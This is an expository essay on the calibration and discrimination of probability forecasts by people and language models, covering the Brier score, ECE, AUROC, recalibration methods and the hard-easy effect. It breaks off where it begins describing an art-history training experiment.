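# When outcome feedback can and cannot repair miscalibration in trained models

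## Calibration, discrimination and two sources of miscalibration

Calibration is the agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. A weather forecaster is calibrated if it rains on 70% of the days to which she gives a 70% chance of rain. A language model is calibrated if 70% of the answers it marks "70% confident" are correct. Calibration is a property of a collection of judgments, so no single outcome can confirm or refute it. It is also different from being right. As Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Large Language Model Failures from Hallucination to Homogenization*, a well-calibrated model that is 70% confident will still be wrong 30% of the time.

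Meteorologists developed the standard ways of scoring probability forecasts. Psychologists borrowed them to study how well people judge their own knowledge, and machine-learning researchers now apply them to language models. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2026) lists three signals of a model's confidence: the probabilities it assigns to the words it generates, the confidence it expresses in words ("I am 80% sure"), and behaviour such as hedging or refusing to answer. One of these can be well calibrated while another is badly calibrated. "Stated confidence" is the probability that a person or a model writes down, which is usually the only number a reader sees.

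Calibration alone does not make stated confidence useful. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense compare two models that are each right 90% of the time, one of which has confidence that tracks its correctness, so its errors stand out. They attribute the difference to calibration, but a model that is right 90% of the time and states 90% confidence in every answer is also perfectly calibrated, and its confidence doesn't help identify the wrong answers. The more useful model also has discrimination, meaning that its stated probabilities separate cases that turn out true from those that turn out false.

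Two kinds of feedback might correct a predictor's miscalibration. Outcome feedback is information about what happened or whether an answer was right, or a reward based on that result. Calibration feedback is a comparison of the predictor's stated probabilities with observed frequencies over many judgments. Whether either kind helps depends on the source of the miscalibration. The source may be a mapping error, in which the predictor has usable information but turns it into the wrong probability. It may also be a discriminative limit, which is a bound on how well the predictor can tell cases apart given what it can observe, knows or is able to compute. These two problems need different repairs, but the most widely used score combines their effects.

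### The Brier score and honest reporting

Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, wanted a way of grading weather forecasts that would give forecasters no reason to announce anything other than what they believed. Under earlier grading systems a forecaster could do better by hedging, or by studying the scoring formula instead of the weather. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the stated probability q and the outcome y, where y is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not:

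Brier score = (1/N) Σ (qᵢ − yᵢ)²

Lower is better. A forecaster who is always certain and always right scores 0, one who is always certain and always wrong scores 1, and one who says 50% every time scores 0.25. (The 1950 version added the squared errors for "rain" and "no rain" together and so ran from 0 to 2. Its figures need halving to compare with modern ones.)

Suppose the true probability of rain is p and the forecaster reports q. The expected score is

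p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q²

= (q − p)² + p(1 − p).

The forecaster cannot change p(1 − p), and (q − p)² is zero only when q equals p. Honest reporting therefore gives the best expected score, and shading the report by 0.1 in either direction raises the expected penalty by 0.01. A score with this property is called a proper scoring rule, which *Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2025) defines as a score whose expected value is lowest when the stated confidence matches the true probability of the outcome. Another example is the logarithmic score, where the penalty is minus the logarithm of the probability given to whatever happened. Other plausible penalties are not proper. If the penalty were the plain distance between q and y, for example, a forecaster who thought rain 60% likely would do best by announcing 100%, with an expected penalty of 0.40 against 0.48 for the honest report.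 Some authors reverse the sign so that higher is better, as do reinforcement learning papers that turn the Brier score into a reward.

A proper scoring rule gives forecasters a reason to report honestly what they can tell, but it gives them no new information. Brier's paper works through ten actual daily forecasts, with rain on three of the days. A forecaster who can't tell the days apart does best by saying 30% every day, which scores 0.21 on the modern scale, where lower is better. The actual forecasts, which did distinguish between days, scored 0.095. Brier also remarks that forecasters can't beat the system by using only zeros and ones if they lack the skill to justify them.

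### ECE and AUROC

Expected calibration error, or ECE, measures calibration on its own. One sorts the judgments into bins of similar stated confidence, finds the gap in each bin between average confidence and the share that were correct, and averages the gaps, giving each bin weight in proportion to its size:

ECE = Σ (n_b/N) |accuracy_b − confidence_b|

If a model states a confidence of about 0.9 on a hundred answers and gets 70 of them right, that bin contributes a gap of 0.2. The result depends on where the bins fall, because errors in opposite directions cancel inside a bin. If a model states 0.62 on answers that are right 52% of the time, and 0.68 on an equal number that are right 78% of the time, it is overconfident by ten points on the first group and underconfident by ten on the second, but a single bin from 0.6 to 0.7 shows no error. Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking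 Early Stopping*, also warn that binned estimates are statistically biased, so small differences in ECE between two systems deserve little weight.

A bigger weakness of ECE is that a predictor can easily drive it to zero. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) describes a predictor that states its overall accuracy as its confidence in every answer, which gives a perfect ECE even though right and wrong answers get the same confidence. For this reason, *CALIBER* (2026), a study of confidence stated before and after a model reasons, reports a measure of discrimination alongside ECE.

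That measure is usually AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) explains it as a bet. If you draw one correct and one incorrect prediction at random and bet that the correct one has the higher confidence, AUROC is how often you would win, with ties counting as half a win. A value of 0.5 is no better than a coin flip, and 1 means that every correct prediction has higher confidence than every incorrect one. AUROC depends only on the order of the confidences, so squeezing them all into the range from 0.90 to 0.99 would not change it as long as their order stayed the same.

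Researchers disagree about whether calibration or discrimination deserves more attention. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense consider AUROC less useful for deployment because it does not show whether confidence scores match actual accuracy. That seems right for a user who has to weigh the expected loss from acting on an answer, but wrong for one who has time to check only ten of a hundred answers and needs only their ranking. Decades earlier, Yates (1982), in *External Correspondence*, complained that psychologists emphasised calibration over more important aspects of forecasting, and placed "the heart of forecasting skill" in how far forecasts vary together with outcomes.

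### Murphy's decomposition

The Brier score responds to calibration and discrimination at once. The meteorologist Allan Murphy showed how to take it apart in *A New Vector Partition of the Probability Score* (1973):

Brier score = calibration error − resolution + outcome variance

To compute the parts, group the judgments by stated probability. Let n_k be the number of judgments with stated probability q_k, let o_k be the fraction of them that came true, and let ō be the fraction that came true overall. Then

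calibration error = Σ (n_k/N)(q_k − o_k)²

resolution = Σ (n_k/N)(o_k − ō)²

outcome variance = ō(1 − ō).

Calibration error is the average squared gap between the stated probability and the observed frequency in each group of predictions. It is similar to ECE, but ECE uses absolute gaps instead of squared ones. Resolution measures how much the observed frequency varies across groups, and it is subtracted because it lowers the score. If events happen equally often whatever the stated probability, resolution is zero.

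The formula for resolution does not include the stated probabilities q_k, so resolution depends only on how the forecasts are sorted into groups. Yates illustrates this with a deliberately absurd stock analyst who states an even number of tenths (0, 0.2, 0.4 and so on) whenever the Dow Jones average rises and an odd number otherwise. The probabilities are nonsense, but the resolution is perfect because anyone who knew the code could read off the outcome. AUROC depends on the order of the probabilities, so it would not detect this analyst's ability to discriminate at all. In practice, higher confidence tends to go with more correct answers, so resolution and AUROC tend to agree.

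Outcome variance depends on the questions, not the predictor. It is largest when half the events happen and small when nearly all or nearly none do, so raw Brier scores from different sets of questions are hard to compare. Yates imagines one diagnostician who scores 0.13 on patients of whom 10% have a disease, and another who scores 0.23 on patients of whom 45% have it. Lower scores are better, but the first diagnostician would have scored 0.09 by stating 10% for every patient. The second did better than the 0.2475 that would have come from stating 45% for every patient.

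Siegert, in *Simplifying and generalising Murphy's Brier score decomposition*, shows that the Brier score falls by exactly the calibration error when every stated probability is replaced with the frequency observed in its group. For example, if 70% of the 90% forecasts came true, they all become 70% forecasts. This is recalibration, which fits a function from stated to corrected probabilities on past outcomes and leaves the predictor itself unchanged. Berta and colleagues prove more generally, for proper scoring rules, that the calibration error is the loss removed by the best possible relabelling of a model's outputs, and that no relabelling can remove the rest. Weather services have long relied on the same fact. Zhu and Ebert, in a guide to checking forecasts, write that calibration can in principle always be corrected statistically but resolution cannot.

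Terms vary between fields. Meteorologists call calibration "reliability". Baranski and Petrusic (1994), in *The calibration and resolution of confidence in perceptual judgments*, note that some psychologists call resolution "discrimination". Berta and colleagues use "refinement error" for the error that remains after recalibration.

### Two predictors with the same calibration gap

Suppose a model gives 100 answers. It has a strong internal signal for 50 of them, and 80% of those are right. The signal is weak for the other 50, and 40% of those are right. Overall, 60 answers are right, so the outcome variance is 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24.

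Predictor A has access to the signal but is overconfident. It predicts 0.95 when the signal is strong and 0.75 when it is weak. Its calibration error is the average of 0.15² and 0.35², or 0.0725. The outcome rates in its two groups each differ by 0.2 from the overall rate of 0.6, so its resolution is 0.2², or 0.04. Predictor B has no access to the signal and always predicts 0.85. Its calibration error is 0.25², or 0.0625, and its resolution is zero. The table shows both predictors before and after recalibration.

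| Predictor | Stated confidence | Calibration error | Resolution | Brier score | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.95 or 0.75 | 0.0725 | 0.04 | 0.2725 | 0.25 | 0.71 |
| A, recalibrated | 0.80 or 0.40 | 0 | 0.04 | 0.20 | 0 | 0.71 |
| B | 0.85 | 0.0625 | 0 | 0.3025 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| B, recalibrated | 0.60 | 0 | 0 | 0.24 | 0 | 0.50 |

Both predictors have an ECE of 0.25 before correction and zero after it, so ECE alone does not distinguish them. But A's corrected confidence separates 50 answers worth trusting from 50 that need checking, while B's shows only that about 60 of the hundred are right. The Brier score can also mislead, because A scores worse before correction (0.2725) than B does after recalibration (0.24), although A's confidence carries more information about which answers are right. A lower Brier score after feedback therefore shows an improvement, but not which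 fault the feedback repaired.

Real models resemble both predictors. *Know When You're Wrong* (2026) found several families of language models whose confidence separated right answers from wrong ones well but was badly calibrated, much like A. *Annotation-Efficient Universal Honesty Alignment* (2025) describes something closer to a recalibrated B. It compared two ways of training a model to give calibrated confidence and found similarly low ECE in most cases, but one method had clearly worse AUROC when there were few labelled examples. The paper suggests that the model had learned little beyond its own average accuracy and was giving confidences close to that average.

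### When limited information causes miscalibration

Predictor B was miscalibrated because it gave a probability of 0.85 when a predictor with no signal should have given 0.60, not because it discriminated poorly. Giving 0.60 instead would make it perfectly calibrated without improving its discrimination. *Decomposing Probabilistic Scores* (Charpentier and Fernandes Machado, 2026) gives a starker example, in which an event has a 90% chance in half of all situations and a 10% chance in the other half. A predictor that always gives 50% has no calibration error, even though it does not distinguish the two halves. So a finding that people or models are overconfident on questions they cannot judge does not show that the overconfidence is beyond repair.

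A limit does lead to miscalibration when reports vary more than the information warrants. Suppose a third predictor, C, also lacks the signal but has hunches, and states 0.80 for a random half of the answers and 0.40 for the rest. Those numbers would be right for A. C's average confidence is 0.60, so it shows no overall overconfidence. But both of its groups are right 60% of the time, so its ECE is 0.20 and its Brier score is 0.28, worse than if it had stated 0.60 throughout. Yates calls this excess variability and reads it as a sign that the forecaster is responding to things unrelated to the event. Most real cues fall between A's signal and C's hunches, and the weaker the cue, the closer the stated probability should stay to the base rate, the overall share of cases that come true. Feedback can teach a predictor to move its numbers closer to the base rate, which removes the calibration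 error but doesn't make the predictor any better at telling cases apart.

A limit also does damage when the mix of cases changes. B's 0.60 was right only for an even split of strong and weak signals. If the share of answers based on weak signals rises to 80%, accuracy drops to 48% and B is overconfident again, while A's corrected numbers are still right.

We cannot always tell from stated confidence alone which fault is present. A model that writes 0.85 after every answer may have no signal, like B, or it may have the signal and write 0.85 regardless. The records are identical in both cases, and recalibration turns both into a constant 0.60. Charpentier and Fernandes Machado distinguish the cases by splitting the expected loss into miscalibration, information that was available to the predictor but lost in the number it issued, and uncertainty that would remain even if it used all its information.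 If the signal was available, the loss of 0.3025 divides into 0.0625 of miscalibration, 0.04 of lost information and 0.20 of remaining uncertainty. If it was not, the miscalibration is the same, no information was lost, and the remaining uncertainty is 0.24. Recalibration reduces only the miscalibration. Recovering lost information requires changing how the predictor produces its number, and reducing the remaining uncertainty requires richer inputs or better data.

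A discriminative limit therefore depends on the predictor and can change over time. Damani and colleagues observe that once a model has written its answer, the answer is either right or wrong, so a probability between 0 and 1 makes sense only for a predictor with limited information or computation. Study, better evidence or more training may move the limit. Unlike recalibration, outcome feedback could in principle move it too, if it showed the predictor which cues go with correct answers.

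### Supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning

Language models receive feedback through training, mainly through two methods. Supervised fine-tuning takes a model that has already learned to predict text and trains it further on examples that pair an input with a desired output. For each example, an algorithm slightly adjusts the model's internal weights to make the desired output more probable. To train confidence this way, one can supply either target numbers for the model to write or a record of which answers were right. Damani and colleagues used such a record to train a separate copy of a model. They gave it problems, solutions and right-or-wrong labels, and trained it to output a probability of correctness under the logarithmic score. Every label is 0 or 1, but because the score is proper, the best output across many cases the model cannot tell apart is the share of them that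 were right. Such training can correct the probabilities and also teach the model to notice features that distinguish good solutions from bad ones.

Reinforcement learning supplies no desired output. The model writes several responses to the same question, a program gives each one a reward, and the training algorithm makes the responses with better rewards more likely. If three of eight responses are correct and get a reward of 1, while the others get 0, the average is 0.375. The algorithm then raises the probability of the three responses above the average and lowers that of the five below it. Group Relative Policy Optimization, the algorithm that Damani and colleagues use, works roughly this way. The update applies to the whole response, including any confidence written in it. Under correctness-only reinforcement learning, which papers call RLVR (reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards),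 a correct answer gets the same reward whether its stated confidence is 55% or 99%, and a wrong answer gets 0 at any confidence. The reward therefore does not directly depend on the stated confidence. A scoring-rule reward adds a term that does, such as the negative of the Brier score.

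## What refitting the probability scale repairs and what it leaves

Recalibration is the simplest use of outcome feedback. It refits the stated probabilities without changing the answers, so task performance stays the same, as *Improving Confidence Estimation in Language Models with Linear Representations of Ambiguity* (2026) notes. This makes it a useful baseline for methods that retrain the whole model. If such a method improves calibration no more than a refit would and does not improve discrimination, it has repaired only a mapping error.

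### Temperature scaling, Platt scaling and isotonic regression

A classifier that chooses among several options first gives each option k a raw score z_k, called a logit, and then converts the logits into probabilities:

p_k = exp(z_k) / Σ_j exp(z_j)

Temperature scaling, which Guo and colleagues proposed for neural networks in 2017, divides all the logits by one positive number T before they are converted to probabilities. A T above 1 moves the probabilities closer together, and a T below 1 moves them further apart. To choose T, one tries values on questions with known answers and keeps the one that gives the best logarithmic score. Dividing by a positive number leaves the logits in the same order, so the model's chosen answer stays the same, as *SupportCal* (2026) points out.

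The method also works on a single stated confidence c, with the log-odds ln(c/(1 − c)) as the logit. A confidence of 95% has log-odds of 2.94. Dividing by T = 2 gives 1.47, which corresponds to a confidence of 81%. The same T turns 75% into 63%. But 50% stays at 50% whatever T is, and no T can move a confidence from one side of 50% to the other. Predictor A in the previous section stated 95% on answers of which 80% were right, and 75% on answers of which only 40% were right. The best temperature for A is about 3, which gives 73% and 59% and lowers ECE only from 0.25 to 0.13.

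Platt scaling, a method from 1999, multiplies the log-odds by a slope a and adds a constant b. With a = 0.97 and b = −1.47, A's two numbers become exactly 80% and 40%. *Wired for Overconfidence* (2026) reports a similar contrast in a real model, Llama-3.2-3B, answering factual questions from the PopQA dataset. The researchers fitted each correction on half of the answers and tested it on the other half. The ECE of the model's stated confidence was 0.568 before correction, 0.302 after temperature scaling and 0.008 after Platt scaling. An overconfident model with an ECE of 0.568 must be wrong more than half the time, so its confidence had to move from above 50% to below it.

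Isotonic regression corrects stated probabilities without assuming a formula. It requires only that the corrected probability never falls as the stated one rises. The method groups answers by stated confidence and finds the share that were right at each level. Wherever a higher level has a lower share than the level below it, the method merges the two and gives both their average, repeating this until no reversals remain. Suppose a model gives ten answers at each of 60%, 70%, 80% and 90%, and gets 4, 6, 5 and 8 of them right. The 70% and 80% levels are out of order, so they merge at 55%, and the corrected probabilities are 40%, 55%, 55% and 80%.

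This flexibility is a disadvantage when there is little data. On MMLU, a broad set of exam questions, *Wired for Overconfidence* reports a raw ECE of 0.176 for the same model. Temperature scaling reduced it to 0.021 and isotonic regression to 0.078. Histogram binning, which replaces the confidence in each bin with that bin's observed frequency and does not require those frequencies to rise with confidence, increased it to 0.232.

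Temperature scaling of a single probability preserves the order of the confidences, as does Platt scaling with a positive slope. AUROC depends only on that order, so these refits don't change it. *Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models* (2026) found positive Platt slopes in all 22 combinations of model and task it examined, so keeping only the most confident answers would have selected the same ones before and after the refit. Isotonic regression can change AUROC slightly, because it creates ties.

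This result applies to binary forecasts. When there are more than two options, temperature scaling can change which of two questions has the more confident answer. Suppose a model assigns 60% and 40% to the two options on one question, and on a second question assigns 55% to one option and splits the rest evenly among four others. With T = 0.5, the top probabilities become 69% and 86%, so the second question now has the more confident answer.

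### Lower ECE without better discrimination

Refitting usually reduces ECE a great deal. *On Calibration of Large Language Models* (2026) reports the ECE of three models' stated confidence on seven datasets. Isotonic regression lowered ECE in 19 of the 21 combinations, in one case from 0.549 to 0.021. The two exceptions already had an ECE below 0.015.

Such drops in ECE are weak evidence that the confidence was informative. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles for Reliable Interpretation* (2026) compares several ways of measuring the confidence of language models that answer questions about another model's internal activity, in this case about a secret word. After recalibration on a random half of the data, almost all the measures had an ECE close to zero on the other half, including the least informative ones. Only AUROC still separated the good measures from the poor ones.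 The correction worked less well when the researchers fitted it on ten of the secret words and tested it on ten others, because some words were harder than others.

In *Confidence Is Not a Promise*, Brom and Weigang (2026) audited typed decision models, which read a text, a question and a list of options and return a probability for each option. They tested the models on 2,000 voice assistant requests in Portuguese and 2,000 in English, each with five possible meanings. For several versions of an open model called Laya, they fitted T on half of the items and measured ECE on the rest.

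| Model and language | T | ECE before | ECE after | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laya multilingual, Portuguese | 1.77 | 0.110 | 0.045 | 0.825 |
| Laya English, Portuguese | 1.10 | 0.051 | 0.039 | 0.802 |
| Laya typed-decisions, Portuguese | 0.55 | 0.158 | 0.041 | 0.818 |
| Laya typed-decisions, English | 0.40 | 0.232 | 0.022 | 0.884 |
| Laya multilingual, fine-tuned, Portuguese | 1.28 | 0.018 | 0.012 | 0.928 |

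The first three models had very different ECEs before scaling and almost the same ECE afterwards. Two had been overconfident (T above 1) and one underconfident (T below 1), but all three were about equally good at separating right answers from wrong ones. The multilingual model has an AUROC of 0.825, which means that when one of its right answers is paired at random with one of its wrong answers, the wrong answer still has the higher confidence about one time in six.

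The refit was still useful. Suppose acting on a wrong answer costs as much as ten human reviews. If confidence is calibrated, the cheapest policy is to act on answers with confidence above 90% and send the rest to a person. With the multilingual model's original confidence, this policy cost 0.99 reviews per item, so it saved almost nothing over reviewing everything. After temperature scaling, it cost 0.79. When a wrong action cost a hundred reviews, scaling reduced the cost from 3.04 to 1.28, which is still more than reviewing everything.

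The last row of the table shows a different use of outcomes. Brom and Weigang fine-tuned the multilingual model on 11,274 labelled requests, which raised its accuracy from 73% to 97% and its AUROC from 0.825 to 0.928. Part of this gain came from learning which requests are common. In a harder version of the test, the two fine-tuned models still chose the right option for 44% and 37% of items when the request was blank, compared with 20% by chance.

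### When training on a proper loss gives calibration

A proper loss is a proper scoring rule used as a training objective in machine learning. The best possible predictor under a proper loss gives every case its true probability, so it is calibrated. Real models fall well short of this predictor. Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues (2023), in *When Does Optimizing a Proper Loss Yield Calibration?*, worked out when such models are calibrated anyway.

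Let f(x) be the stated probability for case x, and y the outcome. The post-processing gap is the amount by which a simple adjustment κ of the stated probabilities could lower the expected squared loss:

pGap(f) = E[(y − f(x))²] − inf_κ E[(y − κ(f(x)))²]

An adjustment counts as simple if the correction κ(v) − v is 1-Lipschitz, so two stated probabilities 0.01 apart must get corrections that differ by at most 0.01. This excludes the abrupt jumps needed to decode the forecasts of Yates's stock analyst, who used even tenths for a rise and odd tenths for a fall.

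The other quantity is the smooth calibration error:

smCE(f) = sup_η E[(y − f(x)) η(f(x))]

Here η is any 1-Lipschitz function with values between −1 and 1. The error is large if outcomes tend to fall on one side of the stated probability in some part of the scale. For predictor B, which always said 85% and was right 60% of the time, it is 0.25. Unlike ECE, it doesn't depend on where anyone draws the edges of bins. The theorem is

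smCE(f)² ≤ pGap(f) ≤ 2 smCE(f).

A predictor is close to smoothly calibrated if and only if no simple adjustment of its outputs would reduce its loss much. Adding a correction η to the outputs lowers the loss by 2E[(y − f)η] − E[η²]. This is at most twice the smooth calibration error, which proves the right-hand inequality. For the left-hand inequality, suppose some η has a correlation of β with the errors. Then the smaller correction βη lowers the loss by at least β². Recalibrating predictor B lowers its Brier score by exactly this minimum, 0.25² = 0.0625. Błasiok and colleagues prove a similar result for the logarithmic loss, with the adjustments applied to logits.

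The theorem suggests why some training methods give calibrated models. With a few more layers, a deep network can apply a simple adjustment to its own outputs. If training has left little to gain from such adjustments, the network must be close to calibrated, even if it is far from the best possible predictor. Suppose the training objective includes a penalty for complexity, and adding an adjustment never raises that penalty by more than λ. A model that minimises the whole objective then has a smooth calibration error of at most √λ, or 0.1 if λ is 0.01.

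Logistic regression can't make these adjustments, because its log-odds have to be a straight-line function of the inputs. Błasiok and colleagues give an example in which half the cases are negative, with x spread evenly from −3 to 1, and half are positive, with x spread evenly from −1 to 3. Between −1 and 1 the true probability is 50% everywhere, but logistic regression fits a rising curve there. Predicting 50% for every case would be perfectly calibrated, but logistic regression fits the miscalibrated curve because it has a lower loss.

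The loss that matters is the loss on new cases. Błasiok and colleagues suggest that older image classifiers were badly calibrated because they fitted small training sets perfectly, so a low training loss did not mean a low loss on new images. Models trained on enormous datasets have less of this problem. This explanation is an informal argument about how networks train, not part of the theorem. The theorem also applies only to probabilities that the loss scores. Training a language model to predict the next word scores its word probabilities, not the number it writes when someone asks how sure it is. Reinforcement learning that rewards only correctness doesn't score any stated probability.

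The theorem does not guarantee discrimination. After recalibration, predictor B has a post-processing gap of zero, but its AUROC is still 0.5. A proper loss rewards better discrimination, but whether training achieves it depends on the inputs and the model.

### One scale for easy and hard cases

A predictor can be calibrated overall and still be wrong about every kind of case. Suppose it has to judge whether claims are true, half of them are, and it sees one piece of evidence x for each. For true claims x has a normal distribution with mean d/2, and for false claims with mean −d/2. The standard deviation is 1 in both cases, so d measures how far apart the evidence for true and false claims lies. The log-odds that a claim is true are the logarithm of the ratio of the two normal densities:

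½[(x + d/2)² − (x − d/2)²] = d·x

The same evidence should therefore produce more confidence when d is larger. A reporter whose scale is tuned to d = 2 always gives log-odds of 2x, so at x = 1 it gives a probability of 88%. The correct probability is 73% if the claim comes from a hard set with d = 1, and 95% if it comes from an easy set with d = 3.

Suppose half of the claims are hard and half are easy, and the reporter calls each claim true or false according to the sign of x. It is right on 69% of the hard claims, with an average confidence of 80%, and on 93% of the easy ones, with an average confidence of 89%. Across both sets, the judgments it makes with 88% confidence are right 83% of the time. A refit would therefore change 88% to 83%, which is still ten points too high for the hard claims in that group and twelve points too low for the easy ones.

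If the reporter can't distinguish hard claims from easy ones, 83% is the best number it can give, and no refit can correct both groups. Brom and Weigang prove a general version of this discriminative limit for systems that act only on selected answers. Accuracy on those answers can't exceed the average probability of the most likely option given the input, taken over the same cases. Changing the threshold or temperature can't raise that ceiling, but adding information to the input can.

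If a cue such as subject separates hard claims from easy ones, feedback can teach the reporter to use it. Comparing stated probabilities with outcomes within each subject would show that the log-odds need to be halved on the hard claims and multiplied by 1.5 on the easy ones. Both corrections are temperature scaling, with T = 2 and T = 2/3, and neither changes the ranking within its group. But a hard claim and an easy claim that were both at 88% move to 73% and 95%, so discrimination over the whole set improves.

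*Clustered Calibration* (2025) looks for such cues in the model's internal representations. It groups cases by representation and fits a correction for each group, with a penalty that keeps it close to the overall correction unless the data justify a difference. In the audit by Brom and Weigang, the type of request might have served as a cue. After temperature scaling, the multilingual model's ECE in Portuguese was 0.045 overall but 0.312 on requests about dates and times. Small groups inflate ECE, but probably not by enough to explain a gap that large.

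### Grouping loss

Grouping loss measures the error that remains when a predictor gives the same number to cases with different true probabilities. Let S be the stated probability, C the frequency with which claims given that number come true, and Q the true probability of a particular claim given its features. The expected Brier score is then

E[(S − Y)²] = E[(S − C)²] + E[(C − Q)²] + E[Q(1 − Q)].

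The three terms are the calibration error, the grouping loss and the uncertainty that remains when one knows the features. For the judgments given 88% in the example above, S is 0.88, C is 0.83 and Q is 0.73 or 0.95. The calibration error is about 0.003 and the grouping loss about 0.012. A refit would remove only the calibration error, the smaller of the two.

The grouping loss depends on which features Q takes into account. It is zero if Q is the probability given x alone, because Q then equals C, and positive if Q also accounts for whether the claim is hard or easy. *Calibrating sufficiently* (2021) works through a case with two normally distributed features, where a predictor that uses only one is perfectly calibrated but loses accuracy by ignoring the other. When the ignored information was available to the predictor, grouping loss is the "lost information" that Charpentier and Fernandes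 Machado separate from miscalibration.

*Beyond calibration* (2022) warns against reading a calibrated score as the true probability of each case. It constructs a classifier that is calibrated and makes the best possible yes-or-no decisions, although its confidence differs from the true probability in every case. Outside constructed examples, the true probabilities are unknown, so researchers can estimate only part of the loss. *Reconfidencing LLMs from the Grouping Loss Perspective* (2024) does this for language models by dividing answers with the same confidence into subgroups and measuring how much the error rate varies between them. This gives a lower bound on the loss because it misses variation within the subgroups.

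People's judgments can contain the same kind of hidden error. Budescu and Johnson (2011), in *A model-based approach for the analysis of the calibration of probability judgments*, reanalysed two experiments in which people stated their confidence before throwing a basketball. In the first, 45 people threw three times from each of 12 spots. At the same stated confidence, throws from further away were less likely to go in, so overconfidence increased with distance, but the pooled calibration curve concealed this. In the second, stated confidence had no significant relation to success after controlling for distance and thrower. The pooled curve rose more steeply than the curves for single distances, so much of the apparent discrimination came from differences in distance. People could see how far away they were, but they didn't fully use that information when stating their confidence.

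### The hard-easy effect in people

In 1977 Sarah Lichtenstein and Baruch Fischhoff reported that people answering general-knowledge questions were overconfident on sets where they got less than about 75% right and underconfident on sets where they got more. Psychologists call this the hard-easy effect. The reporter with its scale tuned to d = 2 shows the same pattern.

Ferrell and McGoey offered a similar explanation in 1980. In their model, people sense how strong the evidence is and use cut-offs to convert that strength into a probability. Evidence above the highest cut-off gets "100%", evidence between that and the next cut-off gets "90%", and so on. When the questions become harder or easier, people move the cut-offs too little or not at all.

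Bjorkman, Juslin and Winman (1995), in *Reply to William R. Ferrell's paper*, objected that attributing the hard-easy effect to a failure to adjust cut-offs merely restates the effect. Any data that show the effect will look like such a failure when someone fits the model to them, and the model does not explain why people fail to adjust. Fixed cut-offs also could not explain the paper's data, in which people who compared weights and rectangles were underconfident by roughly 12 to 15 points on all four sets of comparisons, although their accuracy ranged from 67% to 89%.

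Another explanation is that researchers choose unusual questions. Someone who uses climate to guess which of two cities is farther north will usually be right, but will wrongly choose New York over Rome. If quiz writers favour surprising facts, a sensible rule of thumb will fail more often in the quiz than in ordinary life. Juslin, Winman and Olsson (2000), in *Naive Empiricism and Dogmatism in Confidence Research*, compared 95 sets of results from selected questions with 35 from questions drawn at random from a defined population, such as all the countries in the world. Average confidence was 73% in both, but accuracy was 64% on the selected questions and 72% on the random ones, so overconfidence was 9 points and 1 point respectively. Difficulty explains only part of this difference. Among hard sets matched at 65% accuracy, overconfidence was 10 points for selected questions and 5 for random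 ones.

Random error in people's judgments can also produce the effect. On a two-option question, confidence runs from 50% to 100%, so errors at either end of the scale can only move the number toward the middle. Luck adds to the effect. If someone correctly states 75% throughout but happens to get 80% right on one test and 70% on another, the first test looks easy and the person underconfident, while the second looks hard and the person overconfident. In 17 of their own sets of random questions, Juslin and colleagues found that overconfidence fell by 6.3 points for every 10-point rise in accuracy. After they corrected for the ends of the scale and for luck, it fell by only 2 points, which was not statistically distinguishable from zero. They advise caution about this estimate because each correction relies on assumptions.

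Merkle, in *The disutility of the hard-easy effect in choice confidence*, takes the point about luck further. If c is accuracy on a test and m is average confidence, overconfidence is m − c, and its covariance with accuracy is

cov(c, m − c) = cov(c, m) − var(c).

This is negative whenever average confidence varies less from test to test than accuracy does. Merkle shows that this condition holds for nearly all realistic tests, even when a judge is perfectly calibrated on every item, and concludes that the effect cannot help psychologists choose between explanations. That conclusion seems too strong. The proof draws every test's questions from the same pool, so the tests differ in difficulty only by luck, and these differences shrink as tests get longer. But the reporter with the fixed scale would remain about ten points overconfident on hard claims no matter how many it judged.

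Feedback would also work differently under each explanation. If people fail to move their cut-offs, feedback sorted by difficulty could teach them to, as long as they can tell hard questions from easy ones in advance. If the cause is trick questions, which don't look different from ordinary ones, feedback on a quiz full of them would lower confidence on ordinary questions too. Someone who learned from the selected questions to state 64% confidence on average would be about eight points underconfident on the random ones. If the cause is random error, a refit can move extreme judgments towards the average, but it can't remove the error from each judgment.

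Language models may show the effect for similar reasons. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026), which tests eleven models on five sets of questions, describes the noisy relationship between confidence and accuracy as the simplest explanation of the effect in general. Some models' stated confidence barely differs between easy and hard mathematics, which satisfies Merkle's condition. Differences in difficulty can therefore look like changes in calibration, so an experiment on feedback has to control for difficulty, as an early study of art-history judgments did by selecting its slides.

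## An art-history experiment that trained calibration and discrimination separately

The Brier score can be split into calibration and discrimination for any forecaster, but the split does not show whether people learn the two together. To test this, Stone and Opel (2000), in *Training to Improve Calibration and Discrimination*, trained people in one or the other and measured both. Earlier researchers had trained calibration in one task, such as predicting football games, and discrimination in another, such as identifying handwriting, so the tasks might have caused the different results. Stone and Opel used art history for both.

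### The two treatments

The participants were 84 psychology students who had never taken an art-history course. They looked at slides of artworks, mostly paintings and sculptures, from four periods: Classical, Medieval, Renaissance and Impressionist. For each slide they saw the names of two periods, one correct, and circled the probability that the work came from the later period, from 0% to 100% in steps of 10. They judged 100 slides before training and 100 different slides after it, with twelve seconds for each slide. Before the first round everyone heard a short explanation of calibration, and the researchers promised $20 to each of the three most accurate students.

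Between the rounds, 29 students received calibration feedback. An experimenter plotted each student's first 100 judgments on a graph of stated probabilities against observed frequencies, then explained it to the student privately for two to five minutes. The experimenter mainly advised students to avoid extreme answers where the graph showed they were unjustified. Students kept their graphs for the second round.

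Another 30 students heard a 30-minute lecture on art history. They received a handout listing five to ten characteristics of each period, saw slides that illustrated them, and took a group quiz on 20 slides from the first round. The remaining 25 students, the control group, did an unrelated task.

Stone and Opel call the graph "performance feedback" and the lecture "environmental feedback". The graph might show a student that, of the works she thought were 90% likely to be from the later period, only 65% were, but it contains nothing about art. The lecture explains how to recognise a Renaissance painting, but not how sure to be. The graph should help if the students' problem was a mapping error, but they needed the lecture if they discriminated poorly because they knew little about art.

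### Controlling for accuracy and difficulty

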